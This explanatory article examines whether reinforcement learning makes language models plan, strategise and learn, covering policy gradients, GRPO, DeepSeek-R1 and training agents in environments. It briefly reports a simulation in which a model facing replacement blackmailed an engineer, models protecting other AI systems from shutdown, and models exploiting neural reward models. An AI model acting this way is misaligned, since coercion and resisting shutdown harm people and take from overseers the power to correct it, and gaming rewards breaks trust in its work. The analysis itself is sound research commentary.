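# Whether reinforcement learning makes language models able to plan, strategise and learn in real time

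## What does the claim say, and what would count as planning, strategising and learning?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. For years, developers improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Since late 2024, a growing part of the progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model works on problems, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Many researchers hold that RL produced a new kind of system that plans, strategises and learns as it goes, whereas earlier chatbots only generated text. Others think these systems lack these abilities, or that RL is wrongly credited with them.

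### The basic terms

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected calculations. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights, but they stay fixed in ordinary use.

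The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, specialists class pretraining as imitation learning because the model learns to write as people do. Imitating text can require learning more than word counts. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a summer 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes how Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. He found that it had also learned to detect whether a review was angry or happy, since this helped the prediction.

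In RL, the model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities over next tokens, so RL changes the same probabilities that pretraining shaped.

The reward can come from people or from a program. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), which was used for ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction served as the score. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ordinary training gives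 feedback token by token, while this method rewards a whole sequence of steps that ends in a correct conclusion. This is the main reason to expect planning from it, because a step that looks useless at the time can become more probable if it led to a correct conclusion.

Models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning write at length before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and models that produce it are called reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses a riddle to compare a reasoning model with a model that writes no trace. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line. The reasoning model considers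 a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. It reaches this correct answer even though its comparison of the candidates is rather muddled, so a correct answer at the end of a trace is weak evidence that the written reasons produced it.

An agent is a model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command, then software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next action. *DeepAgent* (2025), a paper on agents with large sets of tools, formally describes a policy that picks each action based on the user's question, the instructions, and earlier actions and results. The software around the model is called the harness, or "scaffolding". It supplies tools, memory and instructions, and can also do some of the planning, so it is easy to credit the model with work that the harness did.

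### The strong claim and the weak one

The weak form of the claim is that RL makes language models better at tasks that take many steps. Understanding AI makes this kind of claim when it says RL "helped to enable" the agentic systems that appeared in the second half of 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a cautious source, similarly credits reasoning systems with breaking problems into smaller steps and comparing alternative answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and science.

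The strong form of the claim is that RL has turned text predictors into systems that pursue goals. A 2024 essay in The New Atlantis made a related argument before there were any reasoning models. It argued that RL was beginning to prove wrong the critics who called language models glorified autocomplete, because RLHF changes the weights and the model no longer follows the statistics of the internet alone. The essay was arguing against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote in 2023 that such models work on "fossilized" human language and lack the world models that understanding requires. It granted that the changes from RL were usually small and that models were still largely representations of the internet. Changed weights are also poor evidence of planning, because RLHF made chatbots politer and wordier too, which nobody would call planning.

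The best-known advocate today is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said only that recent advances had "made it more plausible" that progress would continue towards machines that are "not just chatbots" and can plan and achieve goals over more and more complex tasks. He also said that the best models trailed humans most in planning, especially over long horizons. By February 2026 he had gone further. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that reasoning models "can strategize" to achieve a goal and that later-stage training makes them reasonably good at planning, if not as good as people.

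The claim appeared in its full strong form in September 2026, in Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He distinguished RL that teaches a model to reason towards checkable answers, RL that teaches it to act through tools, and RL that rewards behaviour people approve of. He described the resulting systems as goal-seeking, meaning that they compute the effects of their actions and select the ones that lead to a goal, and said that a larger model with longer training searches better. He cautioned that words such as "seek" are shorthand for behaving *as if* in pursuit of a reward, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight.

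The caveat is in tension with the description. An as-if account can predict behaviour well and still leave open whether any planning happens, since a plant turns to the light without comparing possible futures. But the statement that a system computes the effects of its actions is a claim about its workings, which behaviour alone can't establish. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that imitation, as well as RL, gives models implicit goals. His example was models that act to protect other AI systems from shutdown, which he finds hard to explain by reward and easy to explain as a habit learned from human writing.

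The most pointed doubts come from Rich Sutton, a founder of the RL field, and his former student Khurram Javed, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton's objection about learning is that the models' weights "never change." On planning, he said that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of how its world works and then plans with that model. He exempted games and mathematics, where the rules are known in advance. Javed narrowed the point to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, on a rival approach, and Bengio leads research on a rival approach of his own, so both camps have a stake in the debate.

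This disagreement is partly about what the words mean. Sutton and Bengio could agree on every observation of a language model and still disagree about whether to call what it does planning or learning.

### Planning, and a puzzle with three blocks

Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, judging each action by where the whole sequence ends. In *AI chatbots are bad at planning, but this could soon change* (The Conversation, 2024), Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, gives the example of a driver who joins a slow queue to enter the motorway and so moves faster later. A driver who judged the queue by itself would avoid it.

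Blocksworld, a puzzle of stacking blocks, isolates the difficulty. A player moves one block at a time, onto the table or onto another block, and may move only a block with nothing on top of it. At the start, C is on A, and B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and neither condition is true yet.

Suppose the player judges each move by how many conditions hold right after it. Of the three legal first moves, putting B on C satisfies one condition, while putting C on B or on the table satisfies none. So the player puts B on C, and A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. The only legal move left is to take B off again, which lowers the score, so the player is stuck. Moving C to the table first is better, but then putting A on B and putting B on C score equally well, so the player can't tell from the score that B must go on C first.

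| Route | Moves | Conditions met after each move |
|---|---|---|
| B onto C at once | B onto C, B to table, C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| A onto B too early | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| The plan | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 0, 1, 2 |

The plan's first move adds nothing to this score, so a player who looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer it. A better score would fix this by counting a block only if it and every block beneath it are in the right place. Moving C onto the table would then earn a point, and moving B onto C would earn none. But to devise that score, someone must already have worked out that the tower has to be built from the bottom up, which is most of the planning in this puzzle.

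Language models write one token at a time, and Cristianini warned that this can leave them with no good way to continue from what they have already written. Writing this way doesn't rule out planning, just as a chess player can plan while making one move at a time. The test is whether the probabilities for the next token already reflect where the text has to end up, and nothing in the procedure prevents that. A model can also use a reasoning trace to write out a bad route, recognise that it fails and start again before acting.

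Good evidence of planning would be a model solving unfamiliar problems in which the obvious next step is wrong, with a program checking every move, and still succeeding when the names and goals change and more blocks are added. A correct answer to the puzzle above is poor evidence, because the puzzle appears in textbooks as the Sussman anomaly and its three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, few enough to memorise. The tests that sceptics relied on use larger and stranger versions. Blocksworld problems also come with their rules stated, so even a perfect record on them would not answer Sutton's objection.

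Text labelled "plan" is even weaker evidence. *SEARL* (2026), a paper on agents that store and reuse tools, uses a format in which the agent breaks the task into high-level steps under a "Planning" tag. The tag marks where the designers asked for a plan. To find out whether the plan affects the agent's later actions, an experimenter would have to replace it with a different one and see whether those actions change.

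### Strategising

Bengio uses "strategize" to mean pursuing a goal over several steps, which is hard to tell apart from planning. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, to mean choosing actions based on what other agents with their own aims will do. For example, a good car seller asks one price of a buyer who needs the car today and another of a buyer who has three other offers. Arranging blocks doesn't require strategizing in this sense, because blocks have no aims.

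This suggests testing for strategising by changing only what the other party wants or knows, and checking whether the model's choice shifts in the direction that would improve its outcome. Winning is not enough evidence, because a fixed routine can beat a weak opponent. Talk of bluffs and leverage is not enough either, because pretraining text contains a lot of it.

A case that Bengio cites in The Singju Post transcript shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model is strategising. In a simulation, researchers planted files showing that a new version would replace the model, and emails suggesting that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail. A threat works only by influencing another person's choice, so this looks like strategising. But human writing contains many blackmail plots, and a model that reproduced one would behave the same way. If the model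 still made threats when the engineer had no say over the replacement, imitation would be the better explanation. Bengio says it isn't clear whether such behaviour comes from imitation or later training.

### Learning in real time

A model learns in real time if it gets better at a task because of experience from that task or from earlier use. This definition doesn't specify where the experience is stored, which is the sharpest point of dispute with Sutton. For him, learning that stops when training stops hardly counts as learning. In Javed's finer distinction, new text changes a model's state, and training has already taught the model to respond to such text, but the model itself stays the same. He allows exceptions, such as Cursor, a maker of programming software, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in batches. He counts this as continual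 learning, but of an inefficient kind that can't teach one user's copy something specific.

A model might therefore improve through changes to its weights, through the text of the current session, or through notes that the harness saves for later. All three fit the definition, but they differ greatly in how much information they can hold and how long they keep it.

Evidence of learning would be a rising score over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task, such as a game with undisclosed rules. The test also needs a control in which the model makes the same number of attempts without access to the earlier ones. If scores rise just as much in the control, experience did not cause the improvement. Without the control, several things can be mistaken for learning. Ten tries give ten chances of a lucky success. A stored note that a user is vegetarian improves the next recipe, but looking up a fact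 is learning only in a weak sense. A chatbot that is better in June than in March may be running on a new model.

### Ability, cause and mechanism

People who argue about the claim often answer one question with evidence for another. Whether a model has the ability is a question about its behaviour, which the tests above address without reference to its training.

Showing that RL caused the ability requires comparing the same model before and after RL, on the same problems, with equal numbers of attempts and, ideally, equal amounts of text. Otherwise the gain could come from plans already present in the pretraining text, from longer answers, or from the harness. A model can also learn to reason by imitation alone, through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according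 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The student may then reason well without any RL of its own, although its teacher may have had a lot of RL. Outsiders can rarely make the before-and-after comparison for the leading commercial models, because most developers publish little about how they train them.

Neither high scores nor a clear cause establishes what happens inside the model. A model could solve a Blocksworld problem by recalling patterns from thousands of similar ones, by trying out moves in its reasoning trace, or by using an internal representation of the finished tower to guide its choice of each token. All of these methods could produce the same solution. To tell them apart, researchers have to edit the trace or the network's internal activity and check whether the answer changes as well.

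## How does reinforcement learning change a model trained to predict text?

Pretraining and reinforcement learning change the same weights in much the same way. A program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect a score, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The two stages differ in what the score measures and in who wrote the text being scored.

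### What pretraining scores

A language model can give a probability to a whole text as well as to a single token. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a review of work that combines reinforcement learning and language models, defines the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

Pretraining raises this product for text that people really wrote. Long products become unmanageably small, so developers add up logarithms instead and put a minus sign in front. The result is the next-token loss, which training makes as small as possible:

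L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and π(…) for the probability the model assigns to that token given the earlier ones. Σₜ is the sum over all positions. A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it assigned 0.01 adds 4.61.

When a model is trained to predict text, it receives a correction for every token, so a page of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 corrections. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Suppose the model, writing on its own, would have chosen a bad third word and continued with nonsense. The loss includes the error at the third word but not the nonsense that would have followed, because the model predicts the fourth word from the three that the human author wrote.

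Developers usually turn a base model into one that answers questions with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that this training can hold a model back, because human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

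### What reinforcement learning scores

In RL the model writes the text itself. It receives a question q and produces a whole answer o, and a checker returns one number, the reward r(q, o), for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training tries to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(q, o) ]

E is the average over the training questions and all the answers that a model with weights θ might write to them. Individual tokens do not have their own scores.

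This creates a difficulty. A small change in the weights doesn't alter the mark that a given answer receives, so the checker offers no direction in which to move them. But it does alter how often the model writes that answer. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. The change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the sum turns back into an average over answers that the model writes, which developers can estimate by sampling. The result is the policy gradient:

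∇J(θ) = E[ r(q, o) · Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁; θ) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move each weight, and oₜ is the token at position t of the answer. As in pretraining, the part after Σₜ is the change that would make each token of the answer more probable. The program therefore uses the model's own answer as a text to imitate, but multiplies the resulting change by the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only the correct answers change the weights.

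In practice, developers first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for that question. The result is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because probabilities always add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy. An answer that scores below the baseline has a negative advantage, so the update makes its tokens less probable.

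*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one formula with two settings to describe both imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and RL. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a dataset and every token's change has a weight of 1. In RL, the model writes the text and the reward determines the weight. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, training on correct answers that the current model had just written worked better than training on correct answers collected once at the start. The gap opened late in training, when the model had moved away from its starting point. A method that also made poor answers less likely did better still.

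An RL-trained model is still a network that assigns probabilities to next tokens, so the phrase "only predicts text" fits its mechanics as well as it did before. But RL shapes those probabilities by a different standard, which is how the whole answer turns out. Planning also evaluates steps by their outcome, but a model can improve by this standard through planning, recall or a good rule of thumb, because any change that leads to more correct answers raises J.

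### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Shao and colleagues also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for its reasoning models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, describe it as the predominant way of doing RL with verifiable rewards. It takes the baseline from a group of answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 64 per question in its 2024 work and 16 for its reasoning models.
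2. A program checks each answer and assigns its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
4. Every token in an answer receives the resulting number as its advantage.
5. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

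For answer i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The reward for a correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and the reward for a wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The total advantage of the two correct answers is equal in size and opposite in sign to that of the six wrong ones.

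| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

A rare correct answer to a hard question has a strong effect on the model, as does a rare wrong answer to an easy one. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the question from that group. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero.

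This happens often on hard questions. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 85% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 53% of the time. RL of this kind needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason researchers dispute whether RL adds new abilities or sharpens existing ones.

GRPO also has two brakes. For each token, the update maximises

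min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ) − β · KL

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once ρ has moved beyond the band from 1−ε to 1+ε in the direction of the push, the push stops, so a single batch of answers can't change the model too much. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the price of drifting. This pull towards the reference copy acts even on a group with no correct answer, though it carries no information about the problem. DeepSeek kept β at 0.001 in its main reasoning run and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so over the whole run the model was free to move a long way from where it began.

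### From chat assistants to DeepSeek-R1

The first widespread use of RL on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, after supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, a neural network scores the model's answers, and the model can find answers that score well without being good. A program that compares answers with known solutions is harder to exploit, but it only works for questions that have known solutions.

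OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The model wrote a long reasoning trace before answering, which OpenAI credited to large-scale RL without publishing its training method. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025 in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The most informative part of the paper is the R1-Zero experiment, because it applied RL directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first.

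The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion weights and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct result and using the markers. Both were scored by fixed rules, with a program that compared mathematical answers with the solution and ran code against tests. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score answers because it had seen models exploit them during long reinforcement learning runs.

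During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The reasoning traces grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the model was not rewarded for length. They also included more checking and more attempts at a different approach. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became frequent, which the paper calls an "aha moment".

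R1-Zero shows that a simple reward for correct results can greatly improve a base model and change how it works through a problem. It is less clear how much of that behaviour RL created. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. In their account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL picked out and improved them, "unlocking" existing potential.

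Traces that get longer during training are weak evidence of more planning, because the growth may also come from the training setup. At about step 8,200, the team doubled the longest permitted answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the downward push it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book based on his own runs, credits the work on a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with finding and removing this bias.

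R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in several stages. It sampled new traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers, had them rewritten in a readable, conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them. It then trained the resulting model with RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and ran a final round of RL that combined rewards for correctness with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model could learn to exploit flaws in how those rewards were assigned.

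Fine-tuning on the few thousand cleaned-up traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. The RL that followed raised it to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero. The gap between the two was much larger on a test of following instructions, where R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%. So a model can get much of the mathematical gain by imitation, once RL has produced traces to imitate. The paper also cautions that R1's lively first-person traces mainly reflect DeepSeek's design choices, not human-like intelligence.

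Much of the work since then has repaired or refined GRPO. DAPO, one of the methods in Verma's survey, loosens the upper limit on how far a token's probability may rise and avoids updating on groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. According to Verma, DAPO's developers beat the R1-Zero recipe on AIME with half the training steps, while plain GRPO scored far lower in their tests and collapsed. Another variant, GSPO, applies the probability ratio to whole answers instead of tokens, which prevents a kind of breakdown in models that use only part of their network for each token. Verma also reports that the Qwen team reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation by using on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades each token the student model generates.

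### From answers to agents

R1 could not use tools. DeepSeek had applied little RL to software engineering tasks because checking each attempt took too long, and it reported no large improvement over its earlier chat model on those tasks. Extending the method to agents means replacing the single answer with an episode of acting and observing.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent partly by its use of feedback to adapt its policy. RL can do this adapting during training, while the harness runs the usual loop of tool calls and results. Around the loop developers put an environment: a practice version of the place where the agent is to work, which they can reset, together with a program that checks the outcome. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, gives the example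 of banking websites, for which developers build almost every conceivable sequence of steps that a user might take and then let models loose inside.

An episode might include dozens of tool calls. At the end, the program checks the final state, for instance whether the software now passes its tests, and returns one reward for the whole episode. The trainer resets the environment, runs the same task several more times, and computes advantages within the group as it would for mathematical answers.

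The mathematics hardly changes when an episode includes responses from an environment. The probability of the episode is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and the probabilities of the environment's responses, each given the text before it. The response probabilities don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The update therefore covers only the tokens the model wrote, and training doesn't require a description of how the environment works inside, whether it is a search engine, a code interpreter or a simulated bank.

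Pternea and colleagues distinguish model-based RL, where the agent has or learns a model of its environment, from model-free RL, where it doesn't use one. Policy-gradient training of language models is normally model-free. It rewards actions that turn out well and never scores the language model's expectations about what an action will lead to. Sutton's complaint that no system learns how its world works and then plans with that knowledge is therefore fair as a description of the training objective, but the trained network may still learn to predict consequences. Doing so may earn it more reward, and pretraining has already taught it a lot about how websites and programs behave.

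Long episodes make empty groups more common. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake fails the task, it completes a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time, and about 90% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, had a similar problem when he trained a model with 14 billion weights to repair bugs in full software projects. The training ran stably, but the model did not learn, and he turned to distillation from a stronger model. Larger laboratories can begin with stronger models and easier tasks, but their models must also succeed sometimes before RL has anything to reinforce.

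Each environment also covers only certain tasks. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers, told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation to new situations, "but there are fundamental limitations". Since his company sells environments, Rane has little reason to exaggerate how well training in any one of them generalises.

### Which step deserves the credit?

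A single reward at the end of a long answer doesn't show which steps led to it. RL researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. GRPO sidesteps it by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model solves the three-block puzzle by the detour described earlier, putting B on C and then taking it off again, the two wasted moves get the same credit as the useful ones because the tower ends up right. Similarly, if a long proof has a single mistake in its last line, the update makes every step less likely, including the correct ones.

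Comparing answers corrects some of this. In the group of eight above, suppose a step appears in both correct answers and in three of the six wrong ones. Its pushes add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7. The total is zero for a step that appears in all eight answers, and about −1.7 for one that appears only in three wrong answers. Over many groups, steps that are more common in correct answers than in wrong ones become more probable, even if they look useless when the model takes them.

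A reward for outcomes could teach planning in this way. But the method works by correlating steps with reward, so it needs many attempts. It also relies on the network to treat similar steps alike, since two long answers rarely contain exactly the same step. And the more steps an episode has, the harder it is to detect any one step's effect on the final reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplified, tackles the problem with a second network, called a value model, that estimates the expected reward from each point in the answer. A token that raises this estimate can then receive more credit than one that lowers it. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Guo and colleagues add that the expected reward is especially hard to estimate in long reasoning traces, because the model may later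 revise or contradict what it has written so far. In their comparison on a mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual settings and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage seems to be largely that it needs less computation and tuning.

Another response is to reward the steps themselves. In the version Shao and colleagues tried, a separate network called a process reward model scores each reasoning step. The program normalises the scores within the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer. A good beginning and a later blunder can therefore receive different advantages. In their experiment with the 1.3-billion-weight model, this did better than rewarding outcomes alone.

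Rewarding a model for each step is difficult because someone must know what a good step looks like. Shao and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step judgements made by trained annotators. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero without any neural reward models, including those that score individual steps, because the model might exploit them and because of the cost of retraining them.

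The blocks example shows how step rewards can go wrong even without a neural judge. Under the simple score used earlier, which gives one point for each goal condition met after a move, the correct plan earns 3 points in total and the detour that begins with B onto C earns 4. A trainer that added up the points would therefore reward the detour more. Rewarding only changes in the score gives both routes a total of 2, but the detour's first move still earns more than the plan's first move.

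Some newer methods get finer signals from the model's own attempts. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, a 2025 method for training agents. It compares the actions that different attempts took from the same situation. Shi and colleagues use a copy of the model as its teacher. They show the copy the correct answer, have it write out reasoning towards that answer, and keep only the reasoning that reaches it. The copy then uses this reasoning to set target probabilities for each next token in the ordinary model's answers, so the model can learn even from questions it never solves unaided.

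In a test on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, an hour of training with the new method raised accuracy on biology questions from 30.5% to 55.1%, while an hour of GRPO left it unchanged. After ten hours, the new method had reached 69.0% and GRPO 68.1%. In chemistry the new method kept a clear lead, 82.9% against 73.9%. The new method's inventors measured these scores, which are the best each method reached in the time allowed. The denser signal seems to have sped up learning more reliably than it raised final accuracy.

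### A trained model or an attached planner

All these methods change the language model's weights. An engineer can also leave the model unchanged and pair it with a separate program trained by RL. Cicero, Meta's system for the board game Diplomacy, had a separate planner that chose moves and a language model that negotiated based on those moves.

Pternea and colleagues sorted 24 works published by the end of 2023 by how the language model and RL work together. In some, RL improves the language model or its prompt. In others, a language model helps train an RL agent for a task that has little to do with language, for example by supplying goals or rewards. Where the language model and the RL agent were trained separately and then joined, the language model usually made the plan and the RL agent supplied the individual skills for carrying it out, which is the reverse of how Cicero works.

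When one of these systems plans well, the conclusion to draw depends on its design. If a separate planner chose the moves, the success is evidence about that planner, and the language model on its own would be no better at planning. If a language model arranged skills that another network had learned through RL, its planning came from its own training, which may not have rewarded planning. Bengio's claim is about models whose own weights RL has changed, so only such systems can directly support it.

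### How much of today's training is reinforcement learning?

Developers seldom publish how they divide their computation between pretraining and RL, but the published settings of R1-Zero, from early 2025, give a rough upper limit on the number of tokens it wrote during RL. If every answer had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. RL's share of computation would differ from its share of tokens, because in RL the model has to write each token before it can be trained on it, but pretraining clearly used more computation.

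The proportion has probably grown since, though the evidence is indirect. In February 2026 Rane told Kantrowitz that more than half of the training work at Scale AI involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is an industry estimate of what customers order from one supplier. Pretraining uses mostly web text, which laboratories can collect without such a supplier, so RL could make up most of Scale's work and still be a small part of what a laboratory spends on computing.

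## How does such a system differ from a chatbot that only generates text?

Suppose someone asks for a long weekend in Lisbon for two, with flights and hotel, for under £600. The cheapest flights cost £240 but leave on Thursday, so the trip needs three hotel nights at £130 each and comes to £630. Friday flights cost £300 but need only two nights, so the trip comes to £560. Choosing the cheapest flights first therefore breaks the budget, a mistake similar to making the tempting first move in the blocks puzzle.

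A base model treats the request as text to continue. A likely continuation is the next line of a travel-forum post, such as "We're flexible on dates." *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researchers' guide to language models, identifies this treatment of requests as the main difference between base models and assistants.

A chat assistant trained with RLHF answers the request with a friendly itinerary and believable prices, because its training rewarded replies that people would prefer. Without tools, its only sources for prices are its training text and the conversation, and a reply can please a rater even if no £130 room exists.

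A reasoning model is trained with rewards for correct final answers. Given the fares, it can add up both options in its trace and reject the cheap flight because that option comes to £630. But without tools, it can't detect that the hotel is full.

An agent searches for fares and acts on the results. If the Friday fare rises to £345 at checkout, the total becomes £605, which is over budget, and the agent has to find a cheaper room or another flight. In training, a program checked the final state of a practice booking site, so a £605 booking would have received no reward, regardless of how the agent described it.

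| System | What training scored | Output for the Lisbon request | What comes back after it acts | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Match with human text | More text of the same kind | Nothing | The text so far |
| Chat assistant | Replies people prefer | An itinerary | The user's next message | The conversation |
| Reasoning model | Correct final answers | A trace, then a recommendation | The user's next message | The conversation, and the trace at least until it answers |
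| Agent trained in environments | The state of the environment at the end | Searches, commands and a booking | Prices, error messages, confirmations | Its actions and their results, plus any notes the harness saves |

The weights stay fixed throughout the booking in all four cases. Part of the difference between the reasoning model and the agent is software, since a reasoning model connected to the same booking tools could also try to make the booking. This raises the question of what training in environments adds to the loop.

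### Why imitation goes wrong over many steps

All four systems start from imitation, which has a known weakness in long tasks. Stephane Ross studied it around 2009 using a kart-racing video game. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) explain that the weakness arises because a system's own actions affect the situations it meets next. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving rarely show how to get back from the edge. An imitator that drifts a little enters a situation its training data barely cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course.

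Let ε be the imitator's chance of a mistake at each step in situations the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the imitator would make about Tε of them. In the worst case, it cannot recover from its first mistake, and every later action is wrong too. Since the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε. If ε is 0.001, a task of 100 steps produces 0.1 mistakes on average when mistakes have no lasting effect and about 4.9 in the worst case. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises these averages to 0.2 and about 19.

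Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested a remedy in a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space and that the kart can fall off at any point. Their controller turned a small image of the screen into a steering command five times a second. Training it on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike.

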